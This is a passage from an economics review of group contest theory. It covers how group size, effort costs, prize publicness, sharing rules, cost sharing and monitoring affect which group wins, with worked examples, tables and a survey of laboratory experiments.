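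The result about increasing returns holds only if returns don't increase too fast. Suppose h(e) is e², with valuations distributed as before. At the efforts that solve the equations, each member of an A team that values victory at 100 gives 6.7, and the team is certain to win. A member who gave nothing instead would save 6.7 and reduce the team's chance of winning by only 3.5 percentage points, a loss worth 3.5 to that member, so these efforts are not an equilibrium.

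#### Best and worst efforts in an all-pay contest

*The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information* (Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan, 2013) models contests in which a group's strength is set by its best single effort and the stronger group always wins. The model is meant for contests of ideas, such as the briefs that outside parties file with the United States Supreme Court. Outsiders filed more than 150 in the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act. A brief that repeats another's argument adds very little, but many people write one anyway, which a model with one active member per group cannot explain.

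In Barbieri and colleagues' model, several members can be active because each chooses an effort at random and nobody knows whose will be the highest. This uncertainty makes free-riding worse when more members are active. If two equal groups compete for a public prize of 100 and each has one active member, each group spends 50 on average. The average falls to 28.6 with four active members in each group and to 26.5 with nine. Each group's highest effort also tends to be lower.

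Between unequal groups, this restores Olson's conclusion even though the prize is public. If everybody is active, the group of nine wins 48 per cent of the time and the group of four 52 per cent. The larger group's disadvantage is small and limited, since even a single person facing an enormous group wins only about 63 per cent of the time. It also shrinks as both groups grow, so a group of 900 does almost as well as a group of 400. The disadvantage depends on how many members are active, so the groups would tie if only four of A's nine members took part.

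Contests decided by each group's weakest member can have much more extreme results. Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan (2015), in *The Max-Min Group Contest*, find that these contests, unlike most all-pay auctions, have equilibria in which everybody chooses a definite effort. With a public prize of 100, all 13 people may give the same amount, which can be anything from 0 to 50. The groups tie in all of these equilibria, so each has an even chance of winning. Nobody gains by giving more than their colleagues, and anyone who gives less ensures that their group loses.

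The same contest also has an equilibrium in which people choose their efforts at random from a continuous range. Each member of the larger group, A, then gives nothing with a probability of five-ninths. If any member gives nothing, the group's strength is zero, so A almost always has no strength and wins about one contest in 4,800. This makes each member's contribution nearly pointless, which is why so many give nothing. Theory alone does not determine which equilibrium people will reach, so under this rule the effect of size depends on whether members trust one another to contribute.

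#### Knowing who cares most

Members may also not know how much their colleagues value winning. Eliaz and Wu report a result by Barbieri and Malueg for best-shot contests in which each person's valuation is private. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who values winning highly, but each member also has more colleagues to rely on. Which effect is larger depends on how valuations are distributed. Size helps if most people care little and a few care a great deal, because an extra member could be one of the few. It hurts if high valuations are common, because the group probably has a keen member already. When all valuations from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the effects cancel and groups of different sizes are equally likely to win.

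In *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026) add an entry decision. After learning how much they value the prize, people either enter the contest with their group or take an outside option. The entrant who values the prize least contributes nothing and hopes that a keener group member will win it for everyone. Free-riding therefore partly determines group size, as well as resulting from it.

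The paper then compares what happens when entrants learn different things about one another. If they learn the valuations within their own group, the other members can leave the effort to the one who values the prize most. Boosey and colleagues assume that groups coordinate this way and show that the sum of the highest individual efforts in each group is then larger on average than when entrants learn nothing. If entrants learn everyone's valuation, including those in rival groups, more people enter, but the groups' efforts may rise or fall.

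Most of the analysis concerns groups of equal size, but it also implies that a large group gains more from knowing its own members. Suppose two groups compete, everybody enters and all valuations from 0 to 100 are equally likely. When members know nothing about their colleagues, the best effort in each group averages 16.7, whether the groups have four members or nine. When they know who in their group is keenest, it averages 35.6 in groups of four and 42.6 in groups of nine. If a group of nine meets a group of four, and each knows its own keenest member but not its rival's, the larger group wins about 53 per cent of the time instead of half.

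## Total cost and each member's payoff

With quadratic cost and a public prize, the nine members of group A contribute a total effort of 14.7, and the four members of group B contribute 9.8. Each member of A contributes 1.63 at a cost of 1.33, while each member of B contributes 2.45 at a cost of 3. The total cost is therefore 12 for both groups, even though A contributes 50% more effort.

### Total cost and total effort

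This is not a coincidence of the numbers. In equilibrium a member's effort satisfies e^γ = p(1 − p)Y/n^(1+δ), and the effort costs e^γ/γ. Multiplying that cost by the number of members gives the group's total cost:

C = p(1 − p)Y / (γn^δ)

The product p(1 − p) is the same for both groups, and with a public prize, n^δ equals 1, so the formula gives the same result for both. Suppose that everybody in a group gave 1 per cent more effort. At odds of 60 to 40, the group's chance of winning would rise by 0.24 of a percentage point, whichever group it was. Each member's extra effort produces an equal share of that rise, a ninth in A and a quarter in B, and in equilibrium that share is worth as much to the member as the extra effort costs. Added up over all members, the cost of the extra effort is therefore the same in both groups.

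The parameter σ does not appear in the formula, so the groups' total costs are also equal when members' efforts are complementary. The exact equality depends on costs having the form e^γ/γ. If the prize is at all rival, A's total cost is (n_A/n_B)^(−δ) times B's, which is less than B's at every value of γ. So if a group's contribution is measured by its total cost, the larger group never contributes more than the smaller one in this model, though it can get more effort per unit of cost.

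"Outspending" is accurate when effort is money, every dollar has the same effect, and the cost rises because donors find each further dollar harder to spare. A would then spend $14.7 and B $9.8. But Kolmar and Rommeswinkel show that the same model can also represent constant costs and diminishing returns to each person's spending. In that case, the money spent equals the cost in the formula. Each side spends $12, and A is the favourite because its $12 comes from more people. With a private prize, A, the larger group, would be outspent $3.1 to $1.4 and still win half the time.

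### What each member gets

Subtracting each member's part of this cost from their expected winnings leaves a payoff of

Y/n^δ × [p − p(1 − p)/(γn)]

The second term in the brackets is small. With quadratic cost and a public prize, the cost of effort is about 2 per cent of expected winnings for a member of A and 7.5 per cent for a member of B. A member of B bears an effort cost of only 3 for a 40 per cent chance of winning 100, which helps to explain why small groups compete even when they are likely to lose.

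| Cost of effort | Prize | A's chance of winning | Total cost to A | Total cost to B | Payoff to each of 9 in A | Payoff to each of 4 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (γ = 1) | Public | 50% | 25 | 25 | 47.2 | 43.8 |
| Constant (γ = 1) | Private | 30.8% | 2.4 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| Quadratic (γ = 2) | Public | 60% | 12 | 12 | 58.7 | 37.0 |
| Quadratic (γ = 2) | Private | 50% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
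| Cubic (γ = 3) | Public | 63.2% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 62.3 | 34.9 |
| Cubic (γ = 3) | Private | 56.7% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 10.3 |

In the rows for constant cost, the payoffs assume that members of a group contribute equally.

In every row, members of the larger group are better off than members of the smaller group when the prize is public and worse off when it is private. Esteban and Ray prove this for rising costs in general (Proposition 3). In the last row, A is more likely to win, but each of its members has an expected payoff of 6.2, compared with 10.3 for each member of B.

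When the prize is a public good, members of the larger group have a higher expected payoff because they win more often, contribute less each, and receive as much from a win as members of the smaller group do.

The private half is less obvious, because members of the larger group still save on effort and may still win more often. When efforts add up, a group's chance of winning is its share of the combined effort of both groups. Dividing that chance by the number of members gives one member's share of the combined effort. So each person's expected winnings are proportional to their own effort, at the same rate for everyone in the contest. In the quadratic example, the combined effort is 10 and the prize is 100, so the rate is 10 per unit of effort. A member of A gives 0.56 and expects to win 5.6, while a member of B gives 1.25 and expects to win 12.5.

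If that rate stayed the same, everybody would be better off giving more. Because of free-riding, they stop well short of that, and members of the larger group stop sooner. They save some effort, but each unit they save would have cost them much less than 10.

#### Prizes that are partly private

Esteban and Ray leave open how private a prize must be before members of the smaller group are better off. This threshold can be calculated for prizes that follow the formula Y/n^δ. In large groups each member's cost is negligible, so the ratio of payoffs is approximately (n_A/n_B)^(φ−δ), and members of the larger group do better when φ exceeds δ. With quadratic cost, this happens when the rivalry δ is below one-third. For groups of nine and four the threshold is slightly higher, at about 0.37, because effort is a heavier burden on members of the smaller group. When δ is between 0.37 and 1, the group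 of nine wins more often, but its members are worse off than those in the group of four.

The answer changes if the prize is a mixture of a public part and a private part, as in Esteban and Ray's own model. They show that if any part of the prize is public, members gain from further growth once their group is large enough. Suppose that both parts are worth 100 and that the public part has only a tenth of the weight. With quadratic cost, in a contest between groups of nine and four, members of the larger group expect 10.5 each and members of the smaller group 13.9. But in a contest between groups of 900 and 400, members of the larger group expect 6.0 each and members of the smaller group 4.1. In groups this large, each member's share of the private part is tiny, so almost all of the prize's value to them comes from the public part.

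#### When efforts are strongly complementary

Cheikbossian and Fayat found an exception to the private half of Proposition 3. They measure complementarity by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − σ), which reflects how easily one member's effort can replace another's. With constant cost and a private prize, the larger group wins more often if this elasticity is below 2 (σ < 1/2). Its members are also better off if the elasticity is 1.5 or less (σ ≤ 1/3).

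The second threshold is where the size exponent reaches 1. A's odds of winning are then 9 to 4, which exactly offsets dividing the prize among nine people instead of four. Each member of either group expects to win 7.7 before subtracting the cost of effort. Members of A each exert less effort, so they end up with 7.4, against 6.4 for members of B. Rising costs alone never bring the exponent up to 1, but they reduce the complementarity needed to get there. With quadratic cost, σ = 1/2 is enough.

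For σ between 1/3 and 0.4, whether members of the larger group are better off depends on the groups' actual sizes, even when the ratio is fixed. Cheikbossian and Fayat calculate that at σ = 0.37, members of a group of four are better off than members of a group of two by 0.88, but members of a group of 100 are worse off than members of a group of 50 by 0.14. Effort reduces each member's payoff substantially in a group of two but very little in a group of 50, so the larger group's saving on effort matters only when both groups are small.

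#### Defending against a loss

These payoffs assume that both groups are competing for a gain. Suppose instead that the group of four is trying to take 100 from the group of nine, whose members would share the loss equally, and that the marginal cost of effort is constant. Each of the nine has 11.1 at stake, the same as when the groups compete for a private prize, so the four succeed 69 per cent of the time. Each of the nine expects to lose 8.0, including the cost of effort.

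If a tenth person joins the defenders, the four attackers succeed 71 per cent of the time, but each defender expects to lose only 7.3. The group defends itself less well, but its members are better off because one more person shares the loss. This holds only if the total loss is fixed. If each new member added another 11.1 for the attackers to take, growth would make the defenders worse off.

### How much the contest wastes

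Effort in these contests decides who gets the prize but does not make it bigger, so economists treat the total cost to both groups as waste. According to *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* (1990), early work on rent-seeking assumed that contestants would together spend as much as the prize was worth. The paper shows that when the prize is public, contestants waste less than the average contender has at stake. In the running example, everyone has 100 at stake, and the waste is 50 with constant cost and 24 with quadratic cost.

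Free-riding can greatly reduce the total cost, a possible advantage that *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan, 1991) examined. With quadratic cost and a public prize, the two groups would bear a total cost of 138 instead of 24 if each acted as one body. A would win 69 per cent of the time instead of 60, but each of its members would bear a cost of 10.7 instead of 1.3, leaving a payoff of 58.6, practically the same as with free-riding. The payoff of each member of B would fall from 37.0 to 20.1. So although free-riding lowers the larger group's chance of winning, it doesn't hurt that group's members here when the rival group free-rides too.

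The waste also depends on how people are distributed between the groups. The table divides the same 13 people in three ways.

| Prize | Cost of effort | 12 against 1 | 9 against 4 | 7 against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Constant | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Public | Quadratic | 17.4 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Private | Constant | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Private | Quadratic | 13.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

With a public prize and quadratic cost, waste is greatest when the groups are equal in size, because a little more effort then changes the chances of winning most. Only the ratio of sizes matters, so the waste is also 24 when 900 people compete against 400. With a private prize and quadratic cost, inequality increases waste instead, because a person who competes alone has the whole 100 at stake and bears a cost of 12.5.

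With a private prize and constant cost, the waste doesn't depend on how the 13 people are split between two groups. A formula in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) implies that the waste in this case is (K − 1)Y/N as long as every group takes part, where K is the number of groups, Y the value of the prize and N the number of people. Two groups with 13 members between them therefore waste a thirteenth of the prize, while 13 people who each fought alone would waste twelve-thirteenths.

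Katz and Tokatlidu (1996), in *Group competition for rents*, found that unequal group sizes reduce waste when the winners have no agreed way of dividing the prize and hold a second contest over it. With constant cost, the total waste is about 78 when a group of nine competes against a group of four, and 86 when seven compete against six. Nearly all of it comes from the second contest. Waste is lower with nine against four because the group of four wins the first contest five times in six, and four people waste less fighting over the prize than six or seven would.

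In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, Esteban and Ray measure the intensity of a conflict by the total resources everyone puts in, which can differ between conflicts with the same total cost. With quadratic cost and a public prize, the groups of nine and four put in 24.5 altogether, at a total cost of 24. Groups of 900 and 400 would put in 245 at the same total cost, because each person would put in so little. For a fixed population, though, total effort and total cost both peak when the two groups are equal in size. The measure of polarization that Esteban and Ray connect with conflict also peaks there.

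### Admitting members and changing sides

A group competing for a public prize has an incentive to recruit. With quadratic cost, a tenth member would raise the payoff of each of A's nine existing members from 58.7 to 60.1. If the prize were private, a tenth member would lower that payoff from 5.4 to 4.9, so the nine would prefer not to admit anyone.

Garfinkel (2004) points out in *On The Stability Of Group Formation* that comparing the two groups' payoffs does not show whether a person would gain by switching, because the move changes the sizes of both groups and everyone's effort. In the running example with quadratic cost and a private prize, a member of A who moved to B would raise their payoff from 5.4 to 9.5. The move would lower the payoff of each of the four existing members of B from 11.7 to 9.5, so they would refuse the newcomer if they could.

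In Garfinkel's model the prize is private, costs are constant and the winners may fight over how to divide the prize. If groups cannot refuse newcomers, people keep leaving larger groups for smaller ones until group sizes differ by at most one. Thirteen people in two groups would end up as seven and six. If the prize were public, they would all want to be in the larger group.

Garfinkel also uses free-riding to explain why people would join a group to fight for a private prize. If twelve people fight alone for a prize of 100 at constant cost, they spend 91.7 in total and each expects a net payoff of 0.7. If they form two groups of six and the winners share the prize peacefully, they spend only 8.3 in total and each expects 7.6.

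Such groups are fragile, however. Suppose one of the twelve deserts and fights alone while the other five in that group stay together. The deserter is the only person who could win the full 100. The other group of six gives up because its members have too little to gain, and the deserter beats the remaining five most of the time, for an expected payoff of 69.4. But if the five also split up, six individuals fight one another and the deserter's expected payoff is only 2.8.

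Sánchez-Pagés shows that, for prizes at least as rival as a sum of money, which groups are stable depends on how the remaining members react when someone leaves. If they stay together, the only stable arrangement is for everyone to fight alone. If the group collapses, larger groups can be stable, including a single peaceful group of everyone, provided that sharing does not destroy too much of the prize's value. In Garfinkel's model, members look further ahead and stay if leaving would eventually lead back to everyone fighting alone, even if they would gain at first.

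Esteban and Ray give two reasons for caution in using payoffs to explain which groups form. People may care about belonging to a successful group as well as about their own payoff, much as some firms pursue size as well as profit. Many groups also consist of people who want the same outcome, so they have little choice about which side to join.

### Merging and dividing

Suppose that three groups of four compete at quadratic cost, and that two of them then merge.

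| Prize | Payoff to each person before the merger | Payoff to each of the 8 who merge | Payoff to each of the 4 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30.6 | 57.1 | 38.4 |
| Private | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |

With a public prize, the merger benefits everyone. The partners win more often and spend less effort. The outsiders have one rival instead of two, and its members free-ride more. This assumes that the partners want the same thing. Two movements that each want their own language in the schools cannot gain in this way by merging, because at most one of them will get what it wants.

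With a private prize, the partners in a merger lose and the outsiders gain. Sánchez-Pagés proves that outsiders always benefit from such a merger when cost is constant, which gives everybody a reason to let others merge. Similarly, Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, find that among three contenders, no two gain by forming an alliance if they must fight each other for the prize after beating the outsider.

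Read from right to left, the table also shows the effects of dividing an opponent. If a ruler's group of four splits a rival group of eight into two hostile halves, its own members' payoff falls from 38.4 to 30.6 when the prize is public and from 11.7 to 7.6 when it is private. With a public prize, the opponents lose much more, from 57.1 to 30.6, so "divide and conquer" makes sense for a ruler who wants to weaken each opponent and will accept a loss to do it. With a private prize, the division makes the opponents better off, and they would have reason to split up on their own.

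## How groups share the prize and organise their members

The calculations for private prizes have so far assumed that the winners split the money equally or fight over it afterwards. A group can instead agree before the contest to give more to members who contribute more, which is one of Olson's selective incentives. Nitzan built such agreements into the 1991 paper on free-riding and waste. The winners divide one part of the prize in proportion to effort and split the rest equally. If w is the fraction they divide by effort, a member who gave e in a winning group of n with total effort X receives

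w × (e/X) × Y + (1 − w) × Y/n

Suppose that the nine members of group A win the prize of 100 with a total effort of 30, and that w is one-half. A member who contributed 6 receives 10 for effort and 5.6 as an equal share. A member who contributed nothing receives only the 5.6.

### Dividing everything by effort

When w = 1, a member of A who gives effort e expects to win p_A × (e/X_A) × 100. Since p_A = X_A/S, where S is the combined effort of both groups, this simplifies to 100e/S. A member of B who gives e expects the same amount, so each person's expected winnings depend on their own share of all the effort in the contest, whichever group they belong to.

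With constant cost, everyone therefore has the same first-order condition:

100 × (S − e)/S² = 1

All 13 people give the same effort, so S = 13e and e = 100 × 12/169 = 7.1. A's total effort is 63.9 and B's is 28.4, so A wins nine times in 13, compared with four times in 13 under equal sharing. The size exponent rises from −1 to 1. It would also be 1 with rising costs, because all 13 people would still choose the same effort.

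But the contest now uses up 92.3 of the prize, as much as if 13 individuals had competed separately. Each person's expected payoff is 0.6, down from 3.2 in A and 16.0 in B under equal sharing.

When a group shares the prize according to effort, members work too hard because some of what they gain comes from their colleagues. If each unit of effort is a lottery ticket, a new ticket makes all the existing ones worth less. When group A's members hold 69 per cent of the tickets, about 69 per cent of what a member gains from a new ticket comes from other members of A, and 31 per cent comes from group B. Nitzan and Ueda (2010), in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, credit Amartya Sen with the general point that equal sharing produces too little effort for the group's good and sharing by effort produces too much.

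If both groups use the same intermediate rule, A's chance of winning is (4 + 5w)/13, so the groups tie when they divide half the prize by effort. If they use opposite rules, the rules can matter more than size. Nitzan (1991), in *Rent-Seeking with Non-identical Sharing Rules*, concluded that no equilibrium exists when one group divides everything by effort and the other divides everything equally. Bosco and Gilli (2024), in *Effort Provision and Incentivisation in Tullock Group-Contests with Many Groups*, allow for groups that contribute nothing. Under their conditions, the group that shares equally contributes nothing and the other wins for certain, whether it has nine members or four.

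### Rules that rivals cannot see

In Nitzan and Ueda's model, each group has a leader who wants the members to do as well as possible. The leader chooses w and tells the members, who then choose their efforts. The other group never sees the rule. Nitzan and Ueda defend this assumption by pointing out that outsiders would have little reason to believe an announced rule, since the group could secretly switch to another.

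A leader who changes a hidden rule does not change the rivals' efforts, and can simply choose the w that leads members to give what is best for their group. The lottery tickets show what this w must be. When a group's chance of winning is p, a fraction 1 − p of the gain from a new ticket comes from the rival group. Only this part benefits the group as a whole, so for a purely private prize the best rule is

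w = 1 − p

Each group then puts in as much effort as it would if its members acted as one, so free-riding no longer puts the larger group at a disadvantage. With constant cost, the groups are equally likely to win, and each contributes 25 and divides half the prize among its members according to their effort. With quadratic cost, group A wins 60 per cent of the time.

In the quadratic case, A divides 40 per cent of the prize according to members' effort and B divides 60 per cent this way. B, the weaker group, rewards effort more strongly because more of what its members gain comes from the rival. Nitzan and Ueda suggest that a group that strengthens its incentives may be about to decline. But this assumes that leaders care about their members' payoffs. A leader who cared only about winning would divide the whole prize according to effort.

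If part of the prize is public, the group can reward effort only with the private part, so it has to divide a larger share of that part according to effort. The formula becomes w = (1 − p)/η, where η (eta) is the percentage by which a winner's benefit rises when the private part rises by 1 per cent. When the benefits from the two parts add up, η is the private part's share of each winner's benefit.

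Suppose that costs are constant and that the winning group gets 100 in money to divide, plus a public benefit worth 10 to each member. With equal sharing, A wins 38 per cent of the time. If each group can choose its sharing rule without the other seeing it, both divide 81 per cent of the money by effort, and A wins 58 per cent of the time. A's members then get a higher payoff than B's, 7.0 against 6.3. But both groups would do better with equal sharing, which gives each member 7.4 in A and 19.8 in B.

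Nitzan and Ueda prove that with hidden sharing rules and rising costs, the larger group is more likely to win whenever the prize has any public part. In Esteban and Ray's model, the public share of the prize must be at least 1 − α, where α is the elasticity of marginal cost. When groups choose their own sharing rules, that threshold falls by 1 to −α, so any prize with a public part meets it. The proof covers groups that divide some but not all of the private part by effort. Nitzan and Ueda's abstract makes an exception for purely private prizes, but the exception is narrow, as A's 60 per cent chance with quadratic cost shows.

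### Rules that rivals can see

Some groups publish their sharing rules. In *Sequential Choice of Sharing Rules in Collective Contests*, Balart, Flamand and colleagues give the example of American law firms, which describe their pay in a public directory. Baker & McKenzie reported that its lawyers' salaries and bonuses depended on the hours they billed, and that it expected at least 2,000 hours a year. Shearman & Sterling reported salaries based on seniority and no minimum hours. If the two firms met in court, each would know how the other rewarded effort.

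When members of A can see that B rewards effort more strongly, they expect B to contribute more, and they contribute less themselves because their own efforts would achieve less. Both leaders therefore have a reason to reward effort more than they would if the rules were secret. They may even set w above 1, which means charging every winner an equal fee and paying out the prize and the fees by effort.

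The table shows what happens in the running example with a purely private prize and constant cost.

| How the groups set their rules | w in A | w in B | Combined effort | A's chance of winning | Payoff to each of 9 in A | Payoff to each of 4 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share equally | 0 | 0 | 7.7 | 30.8% | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| Both divide everything by effort | 1 | 1 | 92.3 | 69.2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
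| Hidden rules | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 50% | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Visible rules, set at the same time | 0.95 | 1.13 | 92.3 | 30.8% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Visible rules, A first | 1.00 | 1.09 | 94.4 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Visible rules, B first | 0.92 | 1.00 | 87.5 | 50% | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Balart, Flamand and Troumpounis (2016), in *Strategic choice of sharing rules in collective contests*, found that the smaller group is again the favourite when the leaders set visible rules at the same time and the prize is sufficiently private. A's chance of winning is the same as with equal sharing, but the groups together expend twelve times as much effort.

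The smaller group, B, does better because it has more opponents to discourage. Near this equilibrium, each extra unit of effort from B leads A's nine members to cut their total effort by eight-ninths of a unit, while an extra unit from A leads B's four members to cut theirs by only three-quarters. B's leader therefore gains more than A's by visibly committing to a strong reward for effort.

#### What changes when one group goes first

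Balart and colleagues' later paper shows that the smaller group loses this lead if one group announces its rule before the other. The leader who announces first can then influence the other leader's rule as well as the members' efforts. A's leader wants to reward effort more when B's leader does, but B's leader wants to reward it less when A's leader rewards it more.

If A announces its rule first, its leader chooses a stronger reward than when both groups announce simultaneously, and B's leader responds with a weaker one. If B goes first, its leader chooses a weaker reward, knowing that A's leader will follow. The groups tie in both cases when the prize is purely private, but everyone is better off than under simultaneous announcements only if B goes first. Balart and colleagues show that if the groups could choose when to announce, the smaller group would go first.

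None of this happens if groups cannot charge their members fees. The order then makes no difference, and B's leader always sets w at its maximum of 1. In the example, A sets w at 0.92 and the groups tie.

The smaller group's lead also depends on the prize being almost entirely private. In an example where the winning group gets 100 to divide plus a public benefit for each member, and the groups set visible rules at the same time, A becomes the favourite if the public benefit is worth more than about 1.4 to each member. If it is worth 6.25 or more, A rewards effort so strongly that B's members contribute nothing, which Balart and colleagues call monopolization. If A sets its rules first, this happens once the public benefit reaches about 2.8. If the rules are hidden, B still wins 42 per cent of the time with a public benefit of 10.

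#### More than two groups, and limits set by custom

Bosco and Gilli extend the case of simultaneous, visible rules to any number of groups competing for a private prize at constant cost. With m groups and N people in total, a group of n wins with probability

(N − n) / (N(m − 1))

This falls as n rises. If a group of two joined the contest between the groups of nine and four, the group of nine would win 20 per cent of the time, the group of four 37 per cent and the group of two 43 per cent. Every group takes part, provided that no group's rule takes money from contributors to pay free-riders. Under such a rule, a group's members may prefer to contribute when none of their colleagues do and to stop when all of them do, so no stable outcome exists.

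The direction of the leaders' reactions also generalises. Bosco and Gilli find that only a group with more than half of all the contestants rewards effort more when its rivals do. Every smaller group responds by rewarding effort less.

Custom can limit how strongly a group may reward effort. Gupta's *Prize sharing rules in collective contests* models this limit as a norm that guarantees each member a minimum share. The smaller group generally makes its members compete as hard as the norm allows. The larger group often guarantees a larger share than the norm requires, which reduces competition among its members, and in some cases it does worse in the contest. The running example without fees has the same pattern, with B at its limit and A slightly below its own.

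### Sharing costs instead of the prize

A group can't reward effort with shares of a purely public prize, but it can reimburse some of what members spend to win it. Nitzan and Ueda (2014), in *Cost Sharing in Collective Contests*, point out that some groups do something similar. Unions may spend more of their dues on active members, and university departments may give less teaching to people whose research raises the department's standing.

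In their model, the group pays back a fraction d of every member's cost and collects the money in equal amounts from everybody. A member whose effort costs c(e) ends up paying

(1 − d) × c(e) + d × (average cost in the group)

When d = 1, each member bears an equal share of the group's total cost. In a group of nine, a member who adds a unit of effort then bears a ninth of its cost and receives a ninth of the benefit to the group, so the incentive to free-ride disappears. Nitzan and Ueda show that full cost sharing is the best rule when all members have the same stake in winning and outsiders cannot see the rule. If the prize is partly private, full cost sharing produces the same efforts as the best rule for dividing the prize.

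If both groups share costs fully, the outcome is the same as when each group acts as one body. With a public prize and quadratic cost, A wins 69 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without cost sharing, but both groups bear much higher costs.

#### Members with unequal stakes

Full sharing is no longer best when some members care more about winning than others. Suppose one member of A values winning at 500 and the other eight value it at 50 each, so their total stake is still 900. With quadratic cost and the same reimbursement rate for everyone, the first member contributes ten times as much as each of the others.

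Dividing effort this unevenly raises its total cost. For a total effort of 18, the keenest member gives 10 and the other eight give 1 each, at a total cost of 54. If all nine gave 2, the cost would be only 18. A higher reimbursement rate raises everyone's effort but leaves the ten-to-one ratio unchanged, so the total cost remains three times that of an equal split.

The leader therefore stops short of full sharing. For quadratic cost, Nitzan and Ueda's best rate satisfies

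1 − d + d/n = the sum of the squared shares of the total stake

The right-hand side is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists also use to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The index is 1/9 when nine members have equal stakes, so d is 1. In this example it is 1/3, which makes d 0.75.

These differences can cancel the benefit of cost sharing for a larger group. If B's four members each have 100 at stake, A wins 60 per cent of the time when neither group shares costs, but only 56 per cent when both groups choose their best rates. A wins less often because B organises its identical members more efficiently.

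*Selective Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests* (Nitzan and Ueda, 2016) connects this to what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. Members with high stakes already do more than their efficient share of the work, and a uniform incentive makes them do still more. The best scheme would set each member's reimbursement rate individually. In the example, A would have to reimburse half of the cost of the member with the highest stake and 106 per cent of everyone else's. A group can hardly set such rates if it doesn't know its members' stakes, which they would have a reason to hide.

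Differences in ability do not cause the same problem. If members have equal stakes but some find effort easier, those members do more, as they should. The 2014 paper shows that full cost sharing is still best in this case.

Some managers can set each member's reward individually. Kuang, Lu and Zhu (2026), in *Dividing the Spoils*, study rival managers who divide bonus funds among players fighting separate battles. Both teams have the same number of players, so the results do not show how group size matters.

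### The cost of monitoring

A group can reward effort only if it knows which members contributed, and in the large groups that Olson calls latent, nobody knows. A small group might therefore be able to reward effort when its larger rival can't.

The results would change a great deal if only one group could reward effort or share costs. Suppose that only B, the smaller group, can reward effort, and that it does so with a hidden rule. With a private prize and constant cost, A's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, from 31 per cent when both groups share the prize equally. With a public prize and quadratic cost, A's chance falls from 60 to 43 per cent if B shares its costs and A does not, so the smaller group becomes the favourite.

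Nitzan and Ueda reply in the 2010 paper that free-riding may prevent a large group from organising at all, but that once it has organised and has adequate incentives, its size is an advantage and encourages it to grow further. They thus concede much of Olson's argument about how groups form. In the 2016 paper they also acknowledge that real selective incentives can't be as effective as the ideal ones, since free-riding remains so common.

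A better reply is that the benefit of monitoring can also grow with size. Suppose monitoring costs the same per member in both groups. The table shows the most each group would pay per member to be able to reward effort when its rival already does.

| Contest | Worth to each of 9 in A | Worth to each of 4 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Private prize, constant cost | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Public prize, quadratic cost | 17.1 | 3.8 |

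With the private prize, monitoring that costs 2 per member is worthwhile for B but not for A, which supports the objection. With the public prize, A would pay more than four times as much per member for monitoring as B would. If monitoring costs 10 per member, only A, the larger group, buys it. For the public prize, the objection therefore holds only if monitoring becomes much more expensive per member as a group grows. That is plausible for courage in a demonstration, which someone has to be there to see, but less so for donations or billable hours, which a group can record separately for each person.

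Members who deal with one another repeatedly may not need as much formal monitoring. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, model people who contribute repeatedly but are sometimes temporarily unable to. In their model, adding members strengthens cooperation in a fairly small group but weakens it in one that is already large.

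Even perfect monitoring helps little if members do not trust the group to keep its promise. After a victory, members who contributed little would gain from replacing the agreed rule with equal shares or a fight over the money. In an earlier version of the 2010 paper, Nitzan and Ueda accepted that larger groups may well do worse again if groups cannot commit to any rule.

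## Laboratory experiments with unequal groups

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see how well a group did but rarely how hard each member tried. Sheremeta gives this as the main reason for studying group contests experimentally. Participants receive money or tokens, decide how much to spend on their group's behalf, and keep the rest. The experimenter sets the prize and the group sizes and observes every contribution.

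In most of these experiments, marginal cost is constant because each token put into the contest costs the player one token. Theory then predicts that the two groups are equally likely to win a public prize, and that the smaller group is more likely to win a private prize that the winners share equally. Sheremeta's 2015 review found that the larger group was more likely to win in every study that compared group sizes, even where theory predicted otherwise.

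### All-or-nothing contributions

Rapoport and Bornstein (1989) ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Solving Public Good Problems in Competition Between Equal and Unequal Size Groups*. Forty-eight groups took part once each. In the unequal contests, three people faced five. Each member chose whether to contribute, and the group with more contributors won a public prize. Members of the larger group contributed less often, but their group was still more likely to win.

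The size exponent applies only when people can give any amount, so it does not apply here. When nobody can give more than one unit, a group of three cannot make up for its smaller size by each member giving more, and a group of five is certain to win if four of its members contribute. The cap itself gives the larger group an advantage, as a limit on campaign donations does.

Rapoport and Bornstein made no prediction for self-interested players. Zhang (2016), in *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, made one for a similar game, in which three people again faced five but the prize was private. Each person had one token to contribute or keep, and the winning group divided 18 tokens equally. In both of the game's relevant equilibria, members of the smaller group contribute more often. The table compares these equilibria with the results over 20 rounds and with what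 would happen if everyone decided by tossing a coin.

| | Each of 3 contributes | Each of 5 contributes | Larger group wins | Tie | Smaller group wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with low contributions | 48% | 3% | 2.0% | 17.3% | 80.7% |
| Equilibrium with high contributions | 91% | 74% | 67.1% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| Observed | 64% | 56% | 56.7% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Everybody tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 63.7% | 21.9% | 14.5% |

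The larger group won most often, as one of the theory's two equilibria predicts, but participants contributed less than in that equilibrium. The group of five won less often than it would have if choices had been made by coin toss, so its success may be due more to the rules than to its members' choices.

### Elections with different costs of voting

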